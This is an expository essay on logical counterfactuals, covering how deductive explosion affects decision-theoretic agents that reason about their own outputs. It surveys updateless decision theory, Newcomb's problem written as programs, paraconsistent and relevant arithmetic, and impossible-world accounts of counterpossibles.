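# Why logical counterfactuals suffer deductive explosion, and how updateless decision theory avoids it

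## Choosing between actions when only one is logically possible

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if some false statement of logic or mathematics were true, for example if 13 were not prime, or if a certain computer program returned 2 when it actually returns 1. Such claims are hard to make sense of because the false statement contradicts the rest of mathematics, and in classical logic, the logic mathematicians ordinarily use, every statement follows from a contradiction. Under this rule, called explosion, a false mathematical supposition implies every statement and its negation.

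Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, runs into this difficulty when the agent is a deterministic program. Such an agent has only one logically possible output. If it compares its options by asking what would happen if it returned each of them, all but one of its questions are logical counterfactuals. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, the agent asks these questions anyway. One argument is that this is safe because a program cannot prove what it will return, and so never derives the contradiction.

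### Newcomb's problem as a program

The usual example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. If the being predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. Otherwise it left that box empty. The contents are fixed before you choose, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it holds. Yet most people who take only the opaque box leave with $1,000,000, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

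Philosophers still disagree about what to do. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version in which both boxes are transparent. He calls taking both the rational choice, while granting that most people who do so end up poorer. The people who developed updateless decision theory took that poorer outcome as a sign that the reasoning was flawed.

Now let the chooser be a program, A(), which returns 1 for "take the opaque box" or 2 for "take both". Let the rest of the story be a program too, U(), which contains A() and returns the payoff in dollars:

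```
U():
    prediction = A()
    opaque = 1,000,000 if prediction is 1, otherwise 0
    choice = A()
    if choice is 1, return opaque
    if choice is 2, return opaque + 1,000
```

The predictor here is perfect because it runs the agent. We also assume that A() has access to both source codes, including its own. A program can reconstruct its own full text through a standard technique called quining. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the same technique to let an agent program and a universe program refer to each other.

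A() takes no input and does nothing at random, so its code determines what it returns, just as the rules of multiplication determine the product of 7 and 8. The return value is a mathematical fact even if nobody, including A() itself, has computed it yet. If A() returns 1, then "A() returns 2" is false in the same way as "7 times 8 is 54". An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if I had not dropped the plate, it would not have broken", describes events that could have happened, but no run of this code ends in 2. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible, and Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the word for exactly the conditionals that such an agent needs.

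To get round this by imagining a slightly different program, one that does return 2, we have to decide where in U() to put it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, does this. It finds the point in the world where the agent acts, cuts that point off from its causes, sets it to the action under consideration and leaves everything not downstream of it alone. In the program above, that means overwriting the second call to A() and keeping the result of the first. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the theory recommends taking both whatever p is. But part of that calculation concerns a run in which the same code returns 1 on one line and 2 on another. Soares and Fallenstein make this objection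 about two identical agents playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, where causal reasoning considers outcomes in which one copy cooperates and the other defects, although no such outcome can occur.

Under evidential decision theory, the main rival, an agent rates each action by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that it takes that action. This preserves the link between the two calls instead of cutting it. But the method fails in another way when the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take an action. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent would have to divide zero by zero.

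### Updateless decision theory

Dai set out his alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Timeline of decision theory* dates the post to 13 August 2009 and says the name "updateless decision theory" came later. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that can read its own source code and has a string X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return some string Y, and it should consider what follows if it returns Y rather than Z on input X.

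The most immediate consequence is that every program that calls the algorithm on X receives Y. In Newcomb's problem, both calls to A() change together, so U() returns 1,000,000 if A() returns 1, and 1,000 if A() returns 2. The choice also has consequences for a program that contains no copy of the algorithm but has a differently written procedure that always gives the same answer. Dai calls these logical consequences. A predictor in Newcomb's problem therefore need not run the agent's own code, as long as its method is logically tied to the agent's output.

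The agent accounts for physical consequences by treating the physical universe as one more program, one that contains the agent. If it is unsure which program that is, it cares about a list of them. For each output it might return, it forms a probability distribution over the ways those programs could run, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. Dai acknowledged that an agent cannot work out every logical consequence of a choice, so he gave it a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for some way of forming beliefs about mathematical statements the agent has not proved. This placeholder still has to handle logical counterfactuals, because for every output except the real one, it has to assign probabilities to events on the supposition that a mathematical falsehood is true.

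The word "updateless" refers to a different feature, which Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle shows most clearly. Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, an agent that pays when asked ends with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. After the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on what it has seen drops the tails branch from its calculation, so paying looks like a loss and it refuses. Dai's agent still counts the tails branch, because its output helps to determine what happens there, and so it pays. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents following causal or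 evidential decision theory refuse to pay when Omega asks, although they would have seen the value of agreeing if someone had asked them beforehand.

The 2009 version chose an output for whatever input had arrived. Dai revised this in 2010 so that the agent chooses all its responses at once. A policy is a complete mapping from observations to actions, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the revised rule as a formula. For each policy f the agent computes

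EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the probability that the agent's mathematical intuition gives to that history if the agent implements f. It finds the policy f* with the highest total before it looks at any input. When input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

UDT thus combines two ideas that Soares and Fallenstein distinguish. The first is to choose a policy before updating on observations. The second is to treat the choice as fixing the output of an algorithm, wherever that algorithm or its equivalents occur, instead of the motion of one piece of hardware. Only the second idea makes logical counterfactuals unavoidable. In Newcomb's problem as programmed above, the agent observes nothing, so a policy is just an action, but the problem of evaluating logical counterfactuals still arises in full.

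### Proofs, and conditionals that are true for the wrong reason

Dai's mathematical intuition is too vague to test. The clearest substitute is proof, where the agent derives the consequences of an output in a formal theory. A formal theory consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, all explicit enough for a machine to check. These agents usually use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, as their theory T. A run of a program can be coded as a number, so "A() returns 1" can be expressed in T as a statement of arithmetic.

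A proof in T is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved from two of the axioms, x + 0 = x and x + next(y) = next(x + y), where next(y) is the number after y. Since 1 is next(0), the sum 1 + 1 is next(0) + next(0). This equals next(next(0) + 0) by the second axiom, which equals next(next(0)), or 2, by the first.

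A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Adding the axiom "there is a largest number" to Peano arithmetic makes it inconsistent, because Peano arithmetic already proves that every number has a larger one. A theory is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. For example, a theory that has "7 is even" as its only axiom and doesn't define "even" is consistent, because it can't prove that 7 is not even, but it is unsound because 7 is odd.

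Most of the trouble comes from the material conditional, which is how classical logic interprets "if P then Q". It is false when P is true and Q is false, and true in every other case. "If 7 is even, then Paris is in Japan" is therefore true. Logicians call such a conditional vacuously true, meaning that its if-clause is false, which makes the conditional true whether or not the then-clause is true.

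Suppose again that A() returns 1. The code of U() shows that if A() returns 2, then U() returns 1,000. This conditional is informative, and we can derive it without knowing what A() returns. But because A() does not return 2, "if A() returns 2, then U() returns 0" is also true, and so is the same sentence with five billion in place of 0. All three are true as material conditionals, so we can't identify the informative one by its truth alone. An agent that chooses by such conditionals needs some assurance that the ones it finds are informative.

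### The argument that an updateless agent escapes explosion

In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong offered such an assurance, starting from the claim that logical counterfactuals behave badly because of explosion, the principle that a single contradiction lets one prove and disprove every statement. Explosion is a theorem of classical logic. Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska (2020), in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation*, note that it also holds in intuitionistic logic, which is stricter than classical logic, but fails in paraconsistent logics, which are designed to tolerate contradictions.

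As a remedy, some philosophers and logicians evaluate counterpossibles at impossible worlds, which are points of evaluation where some impossible statement counts as true. The commenter recalled a mathematical paper that tried to give such worlds enough structure to support a notion of logical causation, said that it had not succeeded, and suspected that nobody could. The literature does not go that far. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, finds no clear way to avoid absurd contradictions once one supposes, for example, that 13 is not prime. Reutlinger and colleagues, however, would stipulate the impossible statement and trace only its relevant consequences. New proposals also continue to appear. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) sorts worlds into layers so that some impossible suppositions leave the rules of logic intact. Whether impossible worlds can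 provide a remedy therefore seems unsettled, but an agent that must act still needs a rule it can compute.

The central premise is that a computation cannot prove its own output. The commenter reasoned that if it could, someone could program it to determine its output in advance and then return the opposite, which is a paradox. On this account, the paradox doesn't arise because a program must simulate itself to determine its own output, and each simulation must do the same, without end, so the program never returns anything.

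The commenter concluded from this that UDT avoids explosion when an agent reasons about its own output. That output is logically downstream of the agent's computation, which may decide such facts but may not prove them. An updateless agent asking "what if I returned 2?" therefore has no proof that it returns anything else, and so no contradiction from which explosion could start. The commenter accepted that a supposition about some other mathematical fact, such as the first digit of pi, might still lead to explosion.

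A reply in the same thread challenged the central premise using Löb's 1955 theorem, which states that if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. Suppose a program returns 1 whenever it finds a proof that it returns 1, and can use this fact about itself in proofs. It can then prove that if there is a proof that it returns 1, then it returns 1. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that it returns 1, without simulation or regress. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an agent that does something just because it has proved that it will.

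## How one contradiction proves every statement

The proof that a contradiction implies every statement takes four lines. Let P be any statement that we have both asserted and denied, and let Q be any statement.

```
1. P          premise
2. P or Q     from line 1, by disjunction introduction
3. not P      premise
4. Q          from lines 2 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism
```

Disjunction introduction lets us add "or" and anything we like to a true statement, because "P or Q" claims only that at least one of the two is true. We use disjunctive syllogism to eliminate alternatives. If the keys are in the kitchen or the hall, and they are not in the kitchen, they are in the hall. Each rule is hard to fault by itself, but line 2 is true only because P is true, and line 4 then relies on P being false.

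According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), William of Soissons discovered this argument in the twelfth century, although it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis. Nobody in antiquity seems to have accepted its conclusion, and explosion became standard only when logic became mathematical towards the end of the nineteenth century.

Logicians call a theory trivial if it proves every statement. A trivial theory is useless for calculation because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* points out, it does not distinguish its own principles from their negations.

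### The same proof inside an agent

In the Newcomb example, suppose that A() returns 1, that T proves this, and that the agent now asks what would happen if A() returned 2.

```
1. A() = 1                           T proves this from the code
2. A() = 2                           supposition
3. 1 = 2                             from lines 1 and 2, since both equal A()
4. 1 = 2 or U() = 5,000,000,000      from line 3, by disjunction introduction
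5. 1 ≠ 2                             T proves this
6. U() = 5,000,000,000               from lines 4 and 5, by disjunctive syllogism
```

The proof doesn't depend on the figure of five billion. The same six lines show that U() returns 0, 1,000, or any other number. They also show that taking both boxes pays more than taking one, and that it pays less. The agent can't rank its actions, because every ranking follows from the supposition.

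Keeping the supposition apart from the agent's observations doesn't prevent the contradiction. The agent could write "A() = 2" on a separate scratchpad and leave out everything it has seen itself do. But it would still have to include the source code of A() and the rules of arithmetic, or the supposition would no longer be about this program. If T can derive A() = 1 from the code, the agent can derive it on the scratchpad too.

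### Inconsistency, vacuous truth and missing worlds

People often confuse this problem with two others that also make claims about an output the agent doesn't return trivial. The three have different causes, and the argument that an updateless agent escapes explosion applies to only some of them.

In the derivation above, the agent added a statement to T and made T inconsistent. Whether this happens depends on what T can prove. If T does not prove that A() ≠ 2, then T together with "A() = 2" is consistent, even though "A() = 2" is false. If the two together led to a contradiction, T would prove that A() ≠ 2. The enlarged theory is unsound, but it does not prove every statement.

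A material conditional with a false if-clause is vacuously true whether or not anybody can prove it. In classical logic, T together with P proves Q exactly when T alone proves "if P then Q". So if T refutes "A() = 2", it proves every conditional that begins "if A() returns 2", including the spurious ones, which hold only because A() does not return 2. If T cannot refute "A() = 2", all these conditionals are still true, but T can prove at most one payoff for that action. If it proved two, say 0 and 1,000, it would also prove that 0 = 1,000 if A() returns 2, and so refute "A() = 2". In Newcomb's problem, T can prove the conditional with 1,000 from the code of U(), so in that case it cannot prove one with any other number.

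Counterfactual conditionals can also be trivially true because their if-clause is impossible. Tanaka and Sandgren, in *The Many Faces of Impossibility*, describe the standard way to evaluate counterfactuals, which is to look at the closest possible worlds where the if-clause is true. Suppose I dropped a plate. "If I did not drop the plate, it turned into a swan" is true as a material conditional. The counterfactual "if I had not dropped the plate, it would have turned into a swan" is false, because in the closest worlds where I held on to the plate, it is still a plate. But there is no possible world where A() returns 2, so by the usual convention every counterfactual that starts with "if A() returned 2" counts as true.

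If the escape argument's premise holds, T stays consistent under the supposition, so the agent can't find a proof for every payoff. The argument doesn't change the semantics of counterfactuals, so "if A() had returned 2, U() would have returned five billion" is still true on the standard account.

### Logics in which the proof fails

Another response is to leave the agent's proofs about itself unrestricted but give it a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not prove every statement. One argument for such logics is that people already seem to reason this way. Bohr's theory of the atom held that an orbiting electron does not radiate energy, but it also included Maxwell's equations, which imply that the electron must. Physicists did not infer every statement from this contradiction.

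A simple example is the Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979. Its three truth values are true only, false only, and both true and false. The following table gives the value of a compound statement for each combination of values of its parts.

| P | Q | not P | P and Q | P or Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true |
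| true | both | false | both | true | both |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| both | true | both | both | true | true |
| both | both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both | both |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | both | true | false | both | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

An inference is valid in LP if its conclusion is true or both whenever all its premises are true or both. When P is both and Q is false only, "not P" and "P or Q" are also both. Disjunctive syllogism would infer Q from them, so it is invalid, and the four-line proof fails at its last line. Disjunction introduction is still valid. The Cologne School had already rejected disjunctive syllogism in the late fifteenth century to avoid explosion.

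Someone can use LP without believing that any contradiction is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can read LP's truth values as records of what a person or a database has accepted, which can easily include both a statement and its negation.

However, the same row of the table shows that modus ponens, the step from P and "if P then Q" to Q, is invalid for the material conditional. This is the same loss as before, because "if P then Q" amounts to "not P or Q". It is a serious problem for an agent. The agent may know that if A() returns 2 then U() returns 1,000, and it may suppose that A() returns 2, but in LP it can't conclude that U() returns 1,000. It can't use modus ponens on the spurious conditionals either, which is why they are harmless.

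Relevant logics offer a conditional that supports modus ponens. Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed these logics on the view that explosion is wrong because it lacks any connection between premises and conclusion. A relevant conditional requires such a connection, so "if 7 is even, then Paris is in Japan" is no longer true merely because 7 is odd. These logics must still reject disjunctive syllogism. The rule's defenders and critics have argued over how much that matters, and the critics have tried to identify special conditions under which the rule remains safe.

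### Why the payoffs collapse anyway

An agent needs more than a logic in which some statements don't follow from a contradiction. It needs the wrong payoffs, in particular, not to follow. Here the numbers themselves cause trouble. From A() = 1 and A() = 2 we again get 1 = 2, and then:

```
1 = 2
0 = 1     subtract 1 from both sides
0 = u     multiply both sides by u
```

Since u can be any number, every number equals 0, so all numbers are equal. Any payoff the agent calculates for taking both boxes therefore also equals five billion. The derivation contains no "or" and no "not", so a ban on disjunctive syllogism does not block it. It also does not use the fact that 1 ≠ 2, so it does not rely on a contradiction.

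Whether these steps still work in a different logic depends on how we formulate arithmetic. The most studied version of arithmetic based on relevant logic is R#, which Robert Meyer built in the 1970s by adding Peano's axioms to the relevant logic R. *Relevant Arithmetic* (Meyer 2021, reprinting a 1976 abstract) lists the axiom that x = y if and only if the number after x equals the number after y, which allows the subtraction. *“Strenge” Arithmetics* (Meyer and Restall 1999) states the equality rule that gave us 1 = 2, which is that if x = y, then if x = z, y = z. For the multiplication, *Models of Relevant Arithmetic* (Slaney 2022) notes that R# proves "if a = b, then n times a equals n times b" by induction on n. It concludes that in R# the equation 0 = 1 implies every equation.

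The equation 0 = 1 also implies that every payoff is greater than every other, so payoffs can no longer be ranked. A payoff x is greater than a payoff y if adding some positive number to y gives x, and 0 = 1 implies every such equation.

R# does avoid full explosion. Slaney gives a model with fourteen truth values in which 0 = 1 fails to imply some sentences. Working through his table, we find that one such sentence is "if 0 ≠ 1, then 0 = 1", read as a relevant conditional. But this does not help an agent comparing sums of money. People who study inconsistent mathematics for its own sake take a similar view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* grants that a hypothesis on which all numbers are equal may not be fully trivial, but recommends rejecting it anyway.

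Other false equations imply less. If we add 0 = 3 to R#, we get arithmetic in which numbers count as equal when they differ by a multiple of 3. In Slaney's example, 12 + 7 = 1 then holds, but 12 + 7 = 26 does not. In general, 0 = i implies 0 = j only if i divides j. So in relevant arithmetic we can trace the consequences of some impossible suppositions without proving every equation, which is never possible in classical arithmetic. Meyer used a model with only two numbers to show, by elementary means, that R# alone does not prove 0 = 1, but the agent's difficulty arises because it adds 1 = 2 itself.

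LP gives a different result because the subtraction step fails. Priest has studied models of arithmetic in which some number n equals n + 1. All the numbers from n upwards are then identical, while those below n behave normally, and every truth of ordinary arithmetic still holds (sometimes along with its negation). If n is 1, then 1 = 2 holds without 0 = 1. The axiom behind subtraction still holds, but it is a material conditional, and modus ponens is not valid for material conditionals in LP. Zero therefore stays distinct from the positive numbers, but the positive numbers are all equal, so the agent can't tell $1,000 from $1,000,000.

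Relabeling the actions can keep more payoffs distinct, but it does not solve the problem. We numbered the actions 1 and 2, so the supposition gives 0 = 1. With the labels 1 and 4, it gives 0 = 3, and fewer payoffs merge in R#. In LP, we could use two consecutive numbers larger than any payoff, and Priest's models would then keep all the payoffs distinct. It would be odd, though, if the consequences of an action depended on its label, and the payoffs we want to compare also become equal by a more direct route. If T proves that A() takes one box, it can also prove from the code that U() = 1,000,000. The supposition that A() takes both boxes, together with the same code, gives U() = 1,000. Both numbers equal U(), so 1,000 = 1,000,000, whatever the labels. The agent can avoid this in LP only because it can't derive the payoff of 1,000. With a conditional that supports modus ponens, it could derive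 that payoff, and 1,000 = 1,000,000 would follow again.

Relevant arithmetic also leaves open some questions an agent might want answered. Meyer and Harvey Friedman found a theorem of ordinary Peano arithmetic that R# does not prove, so an agent that gives up disjunctive syllogism loses some ordinary mathematics. The agent would also like to know what does not follow from a supposition. Meyer and Restall report that a strengthened version of R# proves neither "if 0 = 2, then 0 = 1" nor its negation. They replace R with another relevant logic, E, and extend the resulting arithmetic to a system that settles such sentences, in this case in favor of the negation. But that system keeps the axioms that let us derive 0 = 1 from 1 = 2.

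These failures all occur because the agent keeps its proof that A() = 1 while supposing that A() = 2. In 2004, Bryson Brown and Priest proposed a method called chunk and permeate that would keep the proof and the supposition apart. They designed it to model the early calculus, in which mathematicians treated an infinitesimal as nonzero while dividing by it and as zero afterwards. The method splits inconsistent information into consistent chunks, uses ordinary logic within each, and lets only specified conclusions pass from one chunk to another.

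An agent could put "A() = 2" and the code of U() in one chunk and "A() = 1" in another. It would also have to keep at least part of the code of A() out of the first chunk, or A() = 1 might follow there again. Somebody then has to decide what the first chunk includes. If the predictor's copy of A() still returns 1 in that chunk, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If the copy changes with the agent, taking both boxes pays $1,000. The method works with either choice and gives no reason to prefer one, although the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on that choice.

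## Impossible worlds and conditionals with impossible antecedents

We could look for a better account of counterfactuals instead of weakening the agent's logic or dividing its information into chunks. The account should make "if A() returned 2, U() would return 1,000" true, and make the same sentence false when 1,000 is replaced with five billion. Philosophers disagree about whether any account can do this. Vacuists hold that every counterpossible (a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent) is true, while non-vacuists hold that some are true and others false. If the vacuists are right, both sentences about U() are true, and the agent must choose on some basis other than their truth.

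### Why the standard account makes every counterpossible true

On the standard account, developed by Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), a counterfactual is true when its then-clause holds at all the closest possible worlds where its if-clause does. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world in whatever respects matter in the conversation. Lewis allowed for worlds that get closer and closer without end, in which case none is the closest. Bjerring's *On Counterpossibles* therefore treats "if P were true, Q would be true" as true when some possible world where P and Q are both true is closer than any possible world where P is true and Q is false. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds to compare, and the standard account counts the conditional as true.

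Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, shows that the rule that all counterpossibles are true is hard to change. Suppose that the truth of "if P were true, Q would be true" depends only on which possible worlds make P true and which of those also make Q true. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. They can't all be false, because "if P were true, P would be true" seems true even when P is impossible. So they are all true.

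Lewis gave another argument about contradictions, which amounts to explosion inside a conditional. It relies on the principle of deduction within conditionals: if Q would be true if P were, and R follows logically from Q, then R would be true if P were. Suppose P is a contradiction and Q is P itself. Any statement R follows logically from P, so any statement would be true if P were.

```
1. If P were true, P would be true.     every statement implies itself
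2. R follows logically from P.          explosion
3. If P were true, R would be true.     from 1 and 2, by deduction within conditionals
```

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the three principles. Paraconsistent logicians reject explosion. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) keeps classical logic but rejects deduction within conditionals, arguing that an impossible supposition can hold without all its consequences.

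### Adding impossible worlds

The best-known counterexample to vacuism comes from Daniel Nolan. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which means constructing, with ruler and compass, a square of the same area as a given circle, and is impossible. Nolan considers the claim that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in South America would have cared. This seems false, since the children would not have known and had more urgent worries. On the standard account it is true, and so is the claim that they would not have cared.

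In 1997 Nolan proposed keeping the standard truth condition but dropping the restriction to possible worlds. "If P were true, Q would be true" is then true if Q holds at all the closest worlds, possible or impossible, where P holds. At the closest impossible worlds where Hobbes secretly squares the circle, the children still don't care, so the claim that they would have cared is false. Stalnaker had already used one impossible world for convenience, but every statement is true there, so every counterpossible is true on his account. Nolan's approach needs impossible worlds where some statements are not true.

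Berto and colleagues give a simple formal version. At possible worlds, "not", "and" and "or" follow the classical rules. At impossible worlds there are no rules, and the model lists which statements are true. For each statement P, a relation R_P connects a world to the worlds where P is true and other things are equal. "If P were true, Q would be true" is true at a possible world w if Q is true at every world to which R_P connects w.

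They add two requirements. R_P must lead only to worlds where P is true, so every statement counterfactually implies itself. If P is true at w, R_P must also connect w to itself, which makes modus ponens valid. An inference counts as valid if it preserves truth at all possible worlds, so the impossible worlds don't disturb classical reasoning.

Explosion stops because an impossible world need not contain everything that follows from the sentences in it. It can contain "1 = 2 or U() = 5,000,000,000" and "1 ≠ 2" without "U() = 5,000,000,000", so the last step of the agent's derivation fails there. It can also contain "1 = 2" without "0 = 1", which blocks the arithmetical collapse that relevant logic does not prevent.

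But this removes the good inferences along with the bad ones. For any set of statements and any statement outside it, there can be an impossible world where the whole set is true and the extra statement is not. So there are worlds where A() returns 2 and U() returns 1,000, others where A() returns 2 and U() returns 1,001,000, and others where the payoff is five billion. Logic rules out none of them, so the payoff we infer from A() returning 2 depends entirely on how the worlds are ranked. Among other things, the ranking has to determine whether the predictor's copy of A() changes with the agent, which chunk and permeate also left open.

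Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno propose that an impossible world is closer if it contains fewer sentences that are inconsistent with the background facts held fixed. They break ties by counting how many relevant a priori implications between sentences each world preserves. Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful measure, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many. He also points out that this standard is nothing like the one for possible worlds, although people handle both kinds of counterfactual in much the same way.

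A more general constraint is the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, which makes every possible world closer to a possible world than any impossible world is. Formally, if P is true at some possible world, then R_P never leads from a possible world to an impossible one. So when the if-clause is possible, we can ignore impossible worlds, and all the standard inferences hold again. Berto and colleagues use this to answer Williamson's complaint that non-vacuists are left with a weak logic of counterfactuals. They admit that the condition is contentious as a claim about similarity, because a world just like ours except for one trivial impossibility might seem closer than a possible world with no stars. They find it more natural if we read R_P as "the same, other things being equal", since a possible change to a possible world should produce another possible world.

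The condition does not help our agent, though, because every world where A() returns 2 is impossible, and the condition does not rank impossible worlds against each other.

### An ordering that comes from mathematics

Mathematicians have already worked out something that can serve as a ranking for one family of counterpossibles. A problem is algorithmically decidable if some step-by-step procedure correctly answers every yes-or-no question in it after finitely many steps. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure decides the validity problem (whether a given sentence of predicate logic is logically valid). No procedure decides the halting problem (whether a given program eventually stops) or arithmetical truth (whether a given sentence about the natural numbers is true) either.

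Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, compares two conditionals:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too.
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too.

The conditional "if validity in predicate logic were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable" is true, but "if validity in predicate logic were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable" is false. We know this from studying oracle machines, which are idealised computers that can look up the correct answers to one problem. For any program, we can write a sentence of predicate logic that is valid exactly when the program halts, so a machine with an oracle for validity can solve the halting problem. No machine with that oracle can decide arithmetical truth.

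Yet the shared if-clause is impossible. The limit Church and Turing found does not depend on technology or the laws of nature. Jenny also argues that algorithms are abstract objects, which exist either necessarily or not at all. So if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there couldn't have been one.

Jenny builds a ranking from Turing degrees. Two problems have the same degree if an oracle for either one would let a machine solve the other. Each of his worlds is a collection of degrees. If it includes a degree, it also includes all lower ones, and if it includes the degrees of two problems, it also includes the degree of the two combined. A problem is decidable at a world if the collection includes its degree. The smallest collection, which includes only the degree of the problems that are actually decidable, represents the actual world, and moving away from it means adding degrees.

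We evaluate the two conditionals in the smallest collection that includes the validity problem. The halting problem is decidable there because it has the same degree as the validity problem, but arithmetical truth is not, because its degree is higher.

The conditionals mathematicians use can become false when we add to the if-clause. It is true that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would still not be, but it is false that if both were decidable, arithmetical truth would still not be. This counts against the vacuist reply that mathematicians are really using strict conditionals, which claim that Q is true at every possible world where P is, because a strict conditional stays true when we add to its if-clause.

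A better reply is that the first conditional is shorthand for a claim about what an algorithm could do if we gave it an oracle, meaning complete information about the validity problem. We could have that information, so the rephrased conditional is not a counterpossible. Jenny grants that this version gives the right answers, but objects that Hartley Rogers's 1967 textbook, which a generation of mathematicians learned from, introduces the idea with a counterfactual and then tests formal definitions against it. That is good evidence about how people come to understand the theory, but a vacuist can accept it and still maintain that the theorems need only the oracle version.

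Even if Jenny is right, his ranking doesn't extend to an agent's outputs. His worlds differ only in which problems are decidable, while "A() returns 2" is about one run of a program that halts, and what that run returns doesn't depend on which problems are decidable. His worlds also follow classical logic, so contradictions are true in none of them, and conditionals that begin with an explicit contradiction are still vacuously true.

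### How biologists judge two counterpossibles

Jenny relies on what textbook authors wrote. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart, in *Counterpossibles in Science*, an experimental study that shares its main title with his paper, instead asked 86 biologists to judge two conditionals about a standard model of population growth, the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic growth rate, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the habitat can support. The equation treats N as continuous, so a rabbit population that satisfied it would at times include a fraction of a living rabbit, which many philosophers consider impossible.

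The biologists read about the model and about the difference between breaking a law of nature and being metaphysically impossible, or impossible in the strongest sense. They then said whether fractional rabbits were possible. After seeing a graph of the equation, they judged whether a rabbit population that satisfied its assumptions would eventually equal the carrying capacity, and whether it would eventually go extinct. The first conditional was considered true by 51 of the 76 who judged it (67%), and the second was considered false by 54 of 68 (79%). On the vacuist view, both conditionals are true if fractional rabbits are impossible.

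In their written explanations, the biologists mostly appealed to the mathematics. Nobody who judged the first conditional true said it was true because its if-clause was impossible. Many of the 25 who judged it false wrote that the population approaches the carrying capacity, K, without reaching it, or that the population fluctuates around K. McLoone and colleagues count both answers as misunderstandings, but the first is correct. In the equation, a population that starts below K gets ever closer to K and never equals it, so the participants who gave this answer were also reasoning from the mathematics.

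The study has some limits as evidence against vacuism. Of the 69 participants who classified fractional rabbits, 35 thought them metaphysically possible, so about half did not think they were reasoning about an impossibility, though the researchers found no link between these answers and the judgments about the conditionals. The researchers asked the questions in a fixed order, so earlier questions may have influenced later ones. Most importantly, the results show how scientists judge such conditionals, and vacuists can accept the results while maintaining that the judgments are wrong.

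### Williamson's arguments and the replies

Williamson makes this claim, and he stresses that a true counterpossible need not be useful. On his view, "if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true, but Andrew Wiles could not have used it to shorten his proof, because nobody could establish the conditional without first proving the theorem. Vacuism therefore allows a distinction between conditionals that an agent can prove and those that are merely true.

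One of Williamson's arguments against impossible worlds concerns names. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus. Williamson concludes that counterfactuals are about things themselves, so it shouldn't matter which name we use. But an impossible world can contain "Hesperus is bright" without "Phosphorus is bright", so swapping the names can change whether a counterfactual is true.

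Berto and colleagues reply that the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition makes it safe to swap names when the if-clause is possible, as in the rocket case. They think swapping should sometimes fail when the if-clause is impossible. For example, if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, then Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus, but it doesn't follow that Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus. Williamson finds it implausible that ordinary counterfactuals would work differently just for the rare impossible case.

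This dispute matters for the agent. If A() returns 1, then "A()" and "1" are two names for the same number. If we could always swap them, "if A() were 2" would mean the same as "if 1 were 2", which isn't about the program.

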